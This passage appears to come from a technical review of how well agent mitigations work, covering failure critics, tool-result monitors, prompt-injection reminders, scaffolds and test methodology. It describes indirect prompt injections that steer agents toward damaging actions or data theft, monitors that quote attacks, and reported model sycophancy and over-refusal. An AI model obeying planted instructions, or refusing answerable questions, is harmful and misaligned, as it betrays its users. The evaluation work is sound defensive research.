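Qwen failed 81% of GAIA tasks, far above its HotPotQA threshold of 50%. A developer who applied the HotPotQA rates to GAIA would have expected calibrated rollback to gain about 11 points, but it lost 6.7. The GAIA figure comes from only 90 runs, but the gap of nearly 18 points between the expected and actual results is hard to attribute to chance. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026), a review of 348 studies, likewise cautions that the formula doesn't assume that *r* and *d* carry over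 between settings.

A high failure rate also doesn't make interruption useful if the agent can recover from almost none of its failures. Vasudev and colleagues gave Qwen software bugs to fix in a single attempt, with no tools and no chance to test its work. It failed 90% of the time, but the warning had no effect, and rollback lowered the success rate by 2.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

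### Counts decide, not the ratio of rates

Vasudev and colleagues state that *d* / *r* was below 1 in every ALFWorld case where the critic did not reduce success, and at least 1 in every harmful case on the other two benchmarks. Their figures contradict both claims. In the ALFWorld pilot, *d* / *r* was 0.56 / 0.12, or about 4.7, yet success rose. They give GLM's threshold on ALFWorld as 74%, which implies a ratio of about 2.8, yet GLM did slightly better there with rollback. On HotPotQA, GLM's ratio under calibrated rollback was about 0.6, yet its success fell.

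The claim confuses rates with counts. What matters is whether recovered runs outnumber disrupted ones, or *C* > *B*. In terms of rates, this means:

*d* / *r* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

The two conditions are the same only when the agent fails exactly half the time. The pilot had about 8.4 failing runs for every successful one, so the critic could help as long as the disruption rate was less than 8.4 times the recovery rate.

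This mistake affects the practical advice. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a task several times and choosing the best result, instead of interrupting the agent, whenever *d* / *r* is above 1. A developer following that rule would have avoided the critic on ALFWorld, the only benchmark where it helped.

The pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are also unreliable. Qwen's success rate fell in every variant on both benchmarks, but its pooled counts of 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions imply a clear gain. The counts for one set of 100 HotPotQA runs do fit the formula. The critic recovered 7 of Qwen's runs and disrupted 11, and success fell by 4 points.

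### Would a better critic help?

Vasudev and colleagues give two reasons why they think better prediction would not solve the problem. The first is that a bigger critic was no more accurate. They trained 14-billion-parameter critics in four ways, and the best had an AUROC of 0.927, slightly below the small critic's 0.936. They attribute this to a lack of varied training data. But they never let the larger critics interrupt an agent, so this experiment can't show what a more accurate critic would do.

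The paper's other reason is that even a perfect critic would help little. With calibrated rollback on HotPotQA, it would add only 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax, because rollback rescued so few failing runs. This is good evidence that prediction alone can't make rollback very useful. It is also evidence that better prediction could prevent the harm, since a perfect critic would turn MiniMax's loss of 25.5 points into a gain of 4.0.

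*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) offers a way to separate the critic's contribution from the agent's. In the terms used here:

- recovery rate = share of failures detected × share of detected failures repaired
- disruption rate = share of successes wrongly flagged × share of wrongly flagged successes broken

A better critic improves the first factor in each line. The second depends on the kind of interruption and how the agent responds. Detection was the bottleneck in that chemistry work, where the program supplied the correct reference value whenever it flagged a claim. Without that value, detecting more errors may not make the answers more accurate.

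The critic also seems to have been much less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, not how often it raises a false alarm at a particular threshold. In the 100 HotPotQA runs above, the critic interrupted Qwen at least three times on each of 78 questions, though Qwen would have failed only 42 without it. The critic therefore interrupted Qwen at least three times on at least 36 of the 58 questions it would have answered correctly.

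Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 49% when it was interrupted at random, as often as the critic had interrupted it. With the critic's interruptions, the rate was 51% at the usual threshold and 54% at the best of six. These differences are small enough that the critic's timing may have been no better than random.

The study therefore shows that a critic can have a high AUROC and still not prevent failures. It is weaker evidence about a critic that is accurate when it interrupts. Zhang and Chang also conclude that cases like this one don't establish that accurate monitoring is harmful in general. A direct test would keep the interruption the same, change only the rule for when to interrupt, and count recoveries and disruptions under each rule.

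Some of the counted recoveries and disruptions may also be ordinary variation between runs. If someone could always pick the better of two unassisted runs, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA would rise by 11.0 points, more than the 7.7 points the critic recovered. Trying again might therefore recover as many tasks, but picking the better run is hard in practice. When two runs disagreed, the critic chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

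### Predicting whether an interruption will help

A critic's prediction that a run will fail doesn't show whether interrupting it would change the outcome. The run may need only a little help, or it may be beyond rescue. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and then tried continuing, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Calibrating the risk scores can't separate these cases, because it changes the scores without changing their order.

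They then trained a controller on the results of the different options and tested it on 300 new tasks, where GPT-5.4 was the stronger model that could take over.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when predicted failure risk is high | 48% | 37% |
| Hand over when the controller expects it to help | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The controller succeeded more often with fewer handovers. Zhang, Wan and colleagues note that they can't tell how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better times. The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was only to have the same model check its own answer.

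Whether an interruption helps can also depend on what has gone wrong. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a program make a Qwen3-14B agent look at its surroundings again partway through 106 ALFWorld tasks. When the agent's information was already correct, the extra look recovered 2 runs and disrupted 6. When the program had given the agent an observation from two actions earlier, the extra look recovered 17 runs and disrupted 10. Both runs in each pair started from the same state and used the model's most likely output at every step, which removes most of the random variation that affects the critic study.

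Xiao and colleagues used these pairs to train a simple rule for when to look again. Over 300 new runs, the rule raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. It rescued 11 runs that would have failed and disrupted 2 that would have succeeded. It never interrupted a run in which the agent's information was correct.

### Giving the agent a way to recover

The critic told the agent to reconsider but not what to do instead. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested a more specific notice on newer models. They corrupted some tool-call results and had a rule-based monitor check every result. When the monitor found a fault, it described the problem and listed other tools the agent could use. The agent was free to ignore the notice.

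| Of 80 tasks | Completed without notices | Completed with notices | Recovered | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 | 27 | 15 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 23 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 | 25 | 21 | 1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 5 | 20 | 17 | 2 |

All five models gained 12 to 25 points, including the successor to the MiniMax model that did badly with the critic. The list of tools seems to have caused the gains. In a separate test with the two DeepSeek models, the agents completed 29 of 114 runs without warnings, 30 with a general warning attached to every tool result, and 43 when the warnings included the list.

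The notices helped little when agents could usually finish the task anyway. On 32 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 25 both with and without the notices, with two recoveries and two disruptions. On 114 runs without planted faults, the DeepSeek models completed 74 either way, with five recoveries and five disruptions. Using the pessimistic ends of their estimates, Panthi and Abdelfattah calculate that the notices would help more than they hurt only if at least about a third of tasks contained a fault.

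## Warnings and instructions that help some models and harm others

An interceptor that blocks a call stops it regardless of which model proposed it, but a warning or instruction only adds text for the model to read, so its effect depends on how the model responds. In one study, a reminder about planted instructions protected most models but raised an attack's success rate against one small model from 33% to 87%. In another, an instruction on how to design data pipelines eliminated silent failures in Anthropic's small and large models, but the mid-sized model still failed silently more than half the time. These rates were measured on particular model versions and may not hold for others.

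### When a notice has something to fix

Panthi and Abdelfattah's notices about corrupted tool results raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across the four models in their main test. Even without the notices, the agents' standing instructions told them to consider whether each tool result was coherent and usable, but that general advice evidently wasn't enough.

As before, the notices helped mostly where the fault had stopped the agent from finishing. In a simulated shop, Panthi and Abdelfattah planted two kinds of error in the order records that DeepSeek V4 Flash read, using the same 50 tasks for each. When an order's status had an impossible value, the agent completed 6 tasks without notices and 20 with them, and no task went from success to failure. When the payment didn't match the item prices, the agent completed 35 tasks with or without notices, because nine tasks went from failure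 to success and nine went the other way.

Another test used faults based on a published list of real failures in a working agent system. Whoever designed them had not seen the monitor's rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 52 of 80 tasks both with and without notices, and V4 Flash's result didn't change either. The agents could usually finish despite the fault, and the monitor caught only about 46% of the faults. It spotted impossible values well but missed most errors inside plausible text.

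Completion rate may also be the wrong measure here. Without notices, V4 Pro carried a corrupted value into a later tool call or its final answer in 15 of the 61 runs with a traceable corrupted value. Ten of those 15 runs still counted as completed. A notice that kept bad data out of a completed run would prevent harm without changing the completion rate.

### General safety advice

Developers can also add a paragraph of safety advice to an agent's instructions. When Naik and colleagues did this, DeepSeek-V3.2's overall score rose by 5.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.4 points and Gemini 3 Pro 0.3, while GPT-5.2 Pro lost 0.3. That loss amounts to about two of the 580 scenarios, too few to be evidence of harm.

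The three stronger models still failed more than a quarter of the scenarios, so they had room to improve. The advice probably didn't address their most common failure, which was omitting a required call. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the wrong tool more often than they did, and guidance on tools can correct that error.

A warning can also do little for a model that already rarely fails. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 1,072 scenarios under each of two prompts. One prompt told the agent that it was trusted to operate independently, and the other warned it to pay attention to the safety risks of its own actions. Most models behaved unsafely less often with the warning. The Claude models improved little because their rates of unsafe behavior were already low, below 10% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The study had no neutral prompt, so part of the difference may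 come from the first prompt making agents bolder.

The warning also helped most models less in scenarios that tested their robustness, for example by giving them misleading information. An agent that believes a false record probably sees no risk to be careful about.

A safety prompt had a more uniform effect in *SafePro* (2026), cutting unsafe behaviour by 5 to 10% for all three models tested on 100 professional tasks, though the rates remained high. In *The Shadow Self* (2026), a safety prompt fixed some risky runs but may have shifted agents' decisions in unintended ways.

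The model with the highest base rate doesn't always gain most from a mitigation. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested Spotlight, a prompt-based defence, against planted instructions. Attack success fell from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20.6% to 18.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1. For Kimi K2.5 it stayed at about 17.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest base rate of these four models but the largest reduction, in both absolute and relative terms.

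### Reminders that repeat the attacker's words

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, tested a reminder that appears only after a monitor detects a likely attack. The monitor reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. It measures how far each new message or tool result shifts them in a direction associated with misbehaviour, and adds up the shifts. When the total crosses a threshold, the program quotes the passage that contributed most and adds a reminder, for instance that the passage is untrusted data and not an instruction, and the agent then continues.

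They tried this on six open-weight models against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. One set of tasks came from the Slack part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. Two more sets came from InjecAgent. In one, the planted text tells the agent to take a damaging action, and in the other, it tells the agent to read private data and send it to the attacker.

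| Attack success, without → with reminder | AgentDojo Slack | InjecAgent, direct harm | InjecAgent, data stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 7% → 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% → 22% | 13% → 29% | 33% → 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38% → 7% | 13% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Mistral-24B | 55% → 25% | 73% → 0% | 73% → 60% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31% → 22% | 33% → 0% | 53% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% → 0% | 73% → 7% | 60% → 13% |

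On the Slack tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 32% to 14%, and Qwen3-32B's fell to zero. Wang and colleagues write that four of the six models reached zero on both InjecAgent attacks, but in their figures only Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B did.

The InjecAgent rates seem to come from about 15 runs each, so Qwen3-8B's rise from 13% to 29% is only about two more successful attacks and could easily be chance. The rise from 33% to 87%, or from about 5 successful attacks to 13, is much harder to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.008 if the runs are independent). In the terms used for the critic, the reminder disrupted more safe runs than it recovered unsafe ones.

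The monitor had detected every successful InjecAgent attack on all six models. Wang and colleagues blame the reminder, which repeats the attacker's instruction word for word. They argue that a larger model treats the quotation as an example of what not to do, while a small one may mistake it for the latest instruction and follow it.

A separate test gives this explanation some support. It used attacks that split a harmful task into several requests, each acceptable by itself. The researchers compared a reminder that quoted one of the requests with a general warning that quoted nothing. Quoting lowered attack success by 10 to 13 percentage points for the three larger Qwen models but raised it by 10 points for Qwen3-8B, from 30% to 40%. With 40 harmful conversations per model, each difference is only four or five conversations, so the results don't establish the explanation.

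The quoting reminder was still far better than no reminder against the full set of these split-up attacks, cutting attack success from 100% to 40% for Qwen3-8B and from 82% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. One likely reason is that this version ended by telling the agent to say it could not help. An attack counted as successful unless the agent's final response was a refusal, so a small model could pass just by following that instruction. The same reminder can therefore help or harm the same model, depending on the attack.

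The Llama-3.1-8B results also show why a low base rate matters for warnings. Without the reminder, the data-stealing attack succeeded in about one run in 15, so even a perfect reminder could have prevented only one success. The reminder seems to have caused several more successes instead.

Model size predicts these results only roughly. The reminder barely reduced data stealing for Mistral-24B but eliminated it for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Replacing the suspicious passage with a placeholder, instead of warning the model about it, kept attack success at 9% or below in every case tested, including those where the reminder had raised it.

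### An instruction that one model followed too literally

In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) studied an instruction unrelated to attackers. The models wrote data pipelines, which are programs that update a table each time a new batch of records arrives. The online shop might use one to keep a running total of sales. Records can arrive late, out of order or twice, and a pipeline can crash halfway through a batch. A good pipeline should produce the same final table despite these problems.

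Each model wrote five pipelines for each of 40 tasks. Kothari ran every pipeline once on a clean batch, then again under these delivery problems. A silent failure is a pipeline that passes the clean test and later produces a wrong table without raising an error. Kothari counted crashes separately because a crash is obvious at once, while a wrong sales total may go unnoticed for months.

Three Anthropic models wrote pipelines under three conditions. In the first, the prompt didn't mention delivery problems. In the second, it listed the problems and said the final table must be right despite them. In the third, it described a two-stage design that stores the full history of records and then calculates the table from it, but didn't mention the problems. The first figure in each pair below is the silent failure rate, and the second is the rate of all failures, including crashes.

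| Model | No added instruction | List of delivery problems | Two-stage design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 52.2% / 67.5% | 35.1% / 54.5% | 0.0% / 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (middle) | 48.2% / 51.0% | 10.5% / 44.0% | 54.4% / 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (large) | 16.7% / 21.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% | 0.0% / 6.0% |

In the two-stage design, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 had no silent failures, although with 40 tasks the true rates could be as high as 7.5%. Sonnet 5 failed silently in 54.4% of cases. Two further runs gave 53.2% and 55.5%, so this rate is stable.

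It is less clear whether the instruction made Sonnet 5 worse. Comparing the same tasks with and without it shows a rise of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 16.8). The instruction clearly did not give Sonnet 5 the benefit it gave the other two models, and it may have done some harm.

All of Sonnet 5's silent failures with this instruction involved duplicate records, and Kothari traced them to the instruction's wording. The instruction was to store a record "only if it is not already present" in the history. That works when the second copy of a sale arrives in a later batch, because the first copy is already stored. If both copies arrive in the same batch, neither is in the history when the pipeline checks, so it stores both. In Kothari's example, the pipeline reports revenue of 675 instead of 425.

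A pipeline can avoid this with a guard that also checks for duplicates within the batch. Nearly all of Haiku 4.5's and Opus 5's pipelines had one, though the instruction didn't ask for it. Only 67 of Sonnet 5's 200 pipelines did. None of those 67 failed silently on duplicates, but 40% crashed. Of the other 133, 72% produced a wrong table and none crashed on duplicates. Kothari, who had believed the instruction was complete, concludes that it harmed the model that followed it most literally.

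This account explains well why Sonnet 5 still failed. It gives weaker support to the claim that the instruction removed a guard Sonnet 5 would otherwise have written, because the model failed silently almost as often without the instruction. Kothari also identified the mechanism only after seeing the results and didn't test it in a controlled experiment.

The list of delivery problems had a different effect on Sonnet 5. It cut silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5%, but crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%, so the overall failure rate fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. The model had added rules that forbid duplicate records, and the pipelines often stopped when a duplicate violated one of these rules. This is still an improvement if someone is available to fix a crashed pipeline, but it may not be for a shop that needs its sales total every morning.

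The list of problems cut Sonnet 5's silent-failure rate more than Haiku 4.5's, but the two-stage design helped Haiku 4.5 and not Sonnet 5. When crashes are also counted, Haiku 4.5 gained more than Sonnet 5 from both instructions. A developer who tested the two-stage design on only the small and large models would have seen silent failures disappear in both, and would probably have expected the same from the model in between.

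## Failure rates produced by the test setup

Developers call the prompts, tools and control code around a model its scaffold, or harness. The same model can fail several times as often in one scaffold as in another, so a base rate applies to a model in a particular setup. A faulty test can also produce failures that users would never see, and developers who compare results carelessly can credit a mitigation with a benefit that came from something else.

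### The same model in different scaffolds

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in each of three scaffolds, running each of 128 indirect prompt injection cases three times.

| Attack success rate | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

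A perfect mitigation for GLM-5.2 could prevent about 55 successful attacks per hundred attempts in the OpenClaw scaffold, but only 13 in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds. Bai and colleagues suspect that the scaffolds give the model different information about where a request came from and who authorised it, but they did not test this by changing one part of a scaffold at a time.

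*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports an even larger change. The study used an automated attack that adapts a harmful request to the model's replies. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38 to 60% when the model ran inside a research agent.

The choice of model can still matter more than the scaffold. In *ActBench* (2026), changing only the model moved attack success by about 84 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attacks succeeded in at least 73.7% of malicious runs in every scaffold, so changing the scaffold moved the rate by at most about 26 points. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that the scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. If that holds generally, the scaffold will matter more as developers switch to stronger models.

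### When the scaffold does the model's work

A scaffold can also hide failures. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents download trade records from a deliberately unreliable service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the result. In the original scaffold, ordinary code did all of this. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also checked only the form of a submission, not its content, so invented records scored as well as correct ones.

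The researchers then left these jobs to the models and compared each submission with the true records. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0. In the original scaffold, a validator that rejects duplicate records would have looked useless for every model, but it might be essential for a weak model that has to remove duplicates itself.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also ran one model in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, and its score varied by up to 0.267 on the same scale. That is more than twice the 12.4 points that gpt-4o-mini gained from the airline gates on a related test. A developer who added gates and changed scaffolds at the same time could easily attribute the scaffold's effect to the gates.

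### A scaffold that lost the answer options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models four safety tests, first directly and then in three scaffolds. The scaffold that added simple tools and the one that added a critic each lowered the average share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points. The map-reduce scaffold lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%.

Map-reduce splits a question among several calls to the same model:

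1. One call divides the question into sub-questions.
2. Separate "worker" calls each answer one sub-question without seeing the original.
3. A final call reads the original question and the workers' answers, then gives its own answer.

Three of the four tests are multiple-choice. When Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold, half of the questions contained answer options, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts did. In the bias test, for example, the safe answer is often that the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the worker prompts rarely included this option.

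To see how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and ran 200 questions from the bias and truthfulness tests.

| Safe answers, of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
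| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and giving the workers the answer options recovered 103 of them, about 60%. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction alone may have helped. Anyone who puts multiple-choice questions through the original scaffold will see the full drop in safety. But the drop is much weaker evidence about ordinary requests, which rarely include a list of possible answers.

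### Answer format and scoring

Gringras also put 220 questions to five models in two formats, once with answer options and once as open questions. One of the tests measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model is given a description of a user's opinions and fails if it sides with them.

| Failure rate | Multiple-choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 66.3% | 46.7% |
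| Social bias | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Truthfulness | 20.7% | 15.0% |
| Facts about AI | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| General knowledge | 14.6% | 23.8% |

On the three safety tests, changing only the format shifted the failure rate by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. Even the smallest of these shifts affects how many failures a mitigation can prevent. A perfect bias filter would prevent about six failures per hundred answers in one format and fewer than one in the other.

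Part of the gap may come from scoring, because code marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The judge may have been lenient on particular tests, though probably not on all of them, since scores for general knowledge fell. The study's figures have also changed. An earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave the multiple-choice failure rate for bias as 17.0%, three times the revised figure.

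Scoring errors can produce failure rates that look plausible. One of Gringras's programs counted the word "I" at the start of a sentence as a choice of option I. With this error, the gap between two agent frameworks was 48 points, and it shrank to 15 once the program accepted only valid letters. In another check, a keyword search flagged 39.3% of intermediate answers as leaking information, while a language model flagged 4.4% of the same answers. In the circuit study, the test program also failed working oscillators that the real system could simulate.

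*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that government safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics test with the same style of prompt and got different results. The institutes traced the difference to how their programs extracted answers and how long they allowed answers to be.

### Opposite effects on two models

Some differences between models remain after these corrections. On the full 500-question sycophancy test, map-reduce made one model much more sycophantic and another much less.

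| Answers that resisted the user's opinion | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average hides both large changes, neither of which is plausibly due to chance. The changes may have occurred because some sub-questions repeat the user's political views or values. Opus's sub-questions did so for about half the questions and Llama's for about a quarter, and both models sided with the user more often in those cases. This is only a correlation, and the final call includes the user's views whether or not the sub-questions repeat them.

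The result may also depend on the answer format. In the smaller set of paired questions, Opus resisted the user's opinion in 42% of multiple-choice answers and 75% of open ones, while GPT-5.2's rates were closer, at 57% and 60%. It is therefore unclear whether map-reduce would make Opus more sycophantic in an ordinary conversation.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that models respond differently to the same mitigation. Gringras ran 300 questions from the bias test through a chain of four calls, with either minimal review instructions or a forceful instruction to check for bias. Both versions used the same number of calls, so the wording probably caused any difference in accuracy. The forceful instruction lowered accuracy by 1 point for Opus, from 95.0% to 94.0%, but by nearly 23 points for Mistral, from 89.3% to 66.7%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from questions where the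 passage gave a clear answer but the models more often said they could not determine it.

An instruction to check for misconceptions had the opposite effect on 300 truthfulness questions.

| Error rate on truthfulness | Minimal instructions | Forceful instruction | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.7% | 3.0% | 4.7 | 61% |
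| GPT-5.2 | 13.7% | 6.3% | 7.4 | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.3% | 8.3% | 12.0 | 59% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 20.3% | 10.0% | 10.3 | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.7% | 12.3% | 8.4 | 41% |

The instruction removed roughly 40 to 60% of every model's errors, but the absolute benefit ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points, mostly because the models' base error rates differed. Here the base rate is a good guide to which models would gain most. On the bias test, the base rate was not enough to predict which models would gain, because the instruction did more harm than good.

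### Hotel guardrails that came with a better offer

A comparison can also go wrong when the setup changes along with the mitigation. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found this in their own simulation of hotel bookings. A buyer agent and a seller agent, both running on the same model, negotiate over a room and extras such as breakfast or a view. The two guardrails work as follows:

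- The information rule blocks questions and answers about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives.
- The conduct rule limits the compulsory package to essentials and makes everything else an optional extra.

They judged the guardrails by welfare, the total gain from a sale:

welfare = *V* − *C* − *o*

*V* is what the room and its extras are worth to the buyer, *C* is what they cost the seller, and *o* is the value of the buyer's best alternative. Price doesn't appear because it only moves money between the buyer and the seller. If there is no sale, welfare is zero.

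In the first version of the experiment, a seller without guardrails had to offer one package at one price, and the buyer could only accept or reject all of it. A seller with guardrails could list extras separately, and a program chose the best combination for the buyer. Suppose a buyer values a room at 180 and breakfast at 5. The buyer would reject a package of both for 200, but would take the room alone for 170 if breakfast was optional. A seller without guardrails could not make the second offer, so the guardrails got credit for deals made possible by listing extras separately.

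Zhu and Chang then gave both arms the same offer format and the same program for choosing. They used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 30 invented buyers and one conversation per buyer in each condition.

| Average welfare gain from both guardrails | First version | Same format and chooser | 95% confidence interval for the corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
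| 3 billion parameters | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion parameters | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

Most of the guardrails' apparent benefit disappeared for the smallest model, and the middle-sized model did worse with them. The largest model kept most of its gain, but the interval for that gain includes zero. About three-quarters of the gain came from completed sales rising from 77% to 90%, a difference of only four sales among 30 buyers.

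The results are unstable when the conversations are repeated. The four buyers with the largest gains on the 14-billion-parameter model averaged +229 at first, but only +37.6 over three new conversations in each condition, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Some fall was likely because Zhu and Chang had picked the most extreme results, but one of the four gains became a loss.

It is also unclear how often the sellers behaved in the way the guardrails were meant to prevent. When Zhu and Chang replaced the sellers with simple programs, the guardrails' effect depended on that behaviour. The guardrails raised welfare by 18.7 when the seller was programmed to force unwanted extras on buyers, but lowered it by 24.5 when the seller simply maximised profit, because that seller already chose the package with the highest total gain. Buyers gained 44.0 in both cases, so a test that measured only the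 benefit to buyers would have missed the difference.

Zhu and Chang conclude that their first result was invalid and the corrected one was inconclusive. The experiment doesn't show that guardrails fail, and a larger test with the same offer format in both arms might still find a benefit.

### What both arms must share

Test runs with and without a mitigation should differ only in the mitigation, with the same model version, tasks, instructions, tools, answer format, scoring and step limits. Otherwise, a developer can't tell what caused a change in the failure rate. For example, if the online shop adds an interceptor and also rewrites its order look-up to show whether an order has shipped, wrongful cancellations may fall entirely because of the clearer look-up.

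Some mitigations introduce other changes. For example, an interceptor that returns a rejected call gives the agent another attempt. The developer can give the unmitigated agent an extra attempt too, or treat the check and the retry as one mitigation and claim the benefit only for the two together. The developer can also check that the arms match, which is worthwhile given the unexplained gaps in the clinical supervisor's results.

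Both arms also have to run in the scaffold the developer will deploy. A fair comparison in a simplified scaffold measures the mitigation's effect only in that scaffold, and the base rate in the deployed one may be several times higher or lower. The scoring has to match deployment too. If the shop's customers write in their own words, a multiple-choice test of whether the agent would cancel a shipped order is a poor substitute for letting it handle the request and checking what happened to the order.

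## How to measure the rates before deployment

Published rates can help a team choose which mitigations to try, but they were measured on other models, scaffolds and tasks. To find out whether a mitigation will help its own agent, the team has to run that agent with and without the mitigation on the same tasks.

### The procedure

1. Define the failure so that two people, or a short program, would score the same run the same way. "The agent handles cancellations badly" is too vague. "The database shows a cancelled order that had already shipped" is precise enough.
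2. Draw tasks from expected use, such as last month's customer requests, and note what share of real traffic each kind of task makes up.
3. Fix the exact model version, instructions, tools and settings that will go into deployment.
4. Run every task with the mitigation off, and repeat each one a few times if the budget allows.
5. Run the same tasks with the mitigation on and change nothing else.
6. For each run, record what the agent proposed, whether the mitigation fired and why, what the agent did next, and how the task ended.
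7. Calculate the rates with their intervals, and apply a decision rule written down before the first run.

The runs without the mitigation matter even if the team cares only about how safe the final system is. Ho and colleagues point out that some attacks fail without any mitigation because the target refuses them. Without those runs for comparison, the team would credit the mitigation with stopping these attacks too.

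### Weighting hard tasks

Ordinary tasks may produce few failures, so teams often add hard ones. That is sensible as long as they correct for it afterwards. Suppose the online shop tests 100 ordinary cancellation requests and 100 in which the customer argues for a forbidden cancellation. The agent fails 1 of the ordinary tasks and 20 of the hard ones, or 10.5% overall. If hard requests make up 5% of real traffic, the estimated base rate is much lower:

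0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the ordinary tasks, which carry 95% of the weight. One failure in 100 ordinary tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 5.4%. Adding more hard tasks would therefore do little to improve the estimate.

False-block rates need the same correction. Legitimate requests that look suspicious are useful tests, but Ho and colleagues warn that a defence may interrupt them more often than it does typical traffic.

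### What log-only operation can count

Many interceptors can run in a log-only mode, where they record a verdict on each call but block none. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) recommends starting a new set of rules in this mode. Maat is a rule-based validator that checks work passed from one agent to the next, and its log-only mode lets a company see what the rules would have blocked while it is still adjusting them.

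If the agent can't see the verdicts, it behaves in a log-only run as it would with the mitigation off, so one set of runs gives the base rate, the firing rate and a first estimate of the capture and false-block rates. These runs can't show what the agent would have done after a block, when it might find a safe route, give up, or try something just as harmful.

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They logged 7,200 runs of an agent working in a sandboxed computer and had a second model score the risk of each action. They then asked what would happen if an interceptor refused high-scoring actions and let the agent try again. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent broke the sandbox's safety policy, for a looser and a stricter interceptor.

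| Share of runs with harm | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Logged runs, no interceptor | 34.5% | 34.5% |
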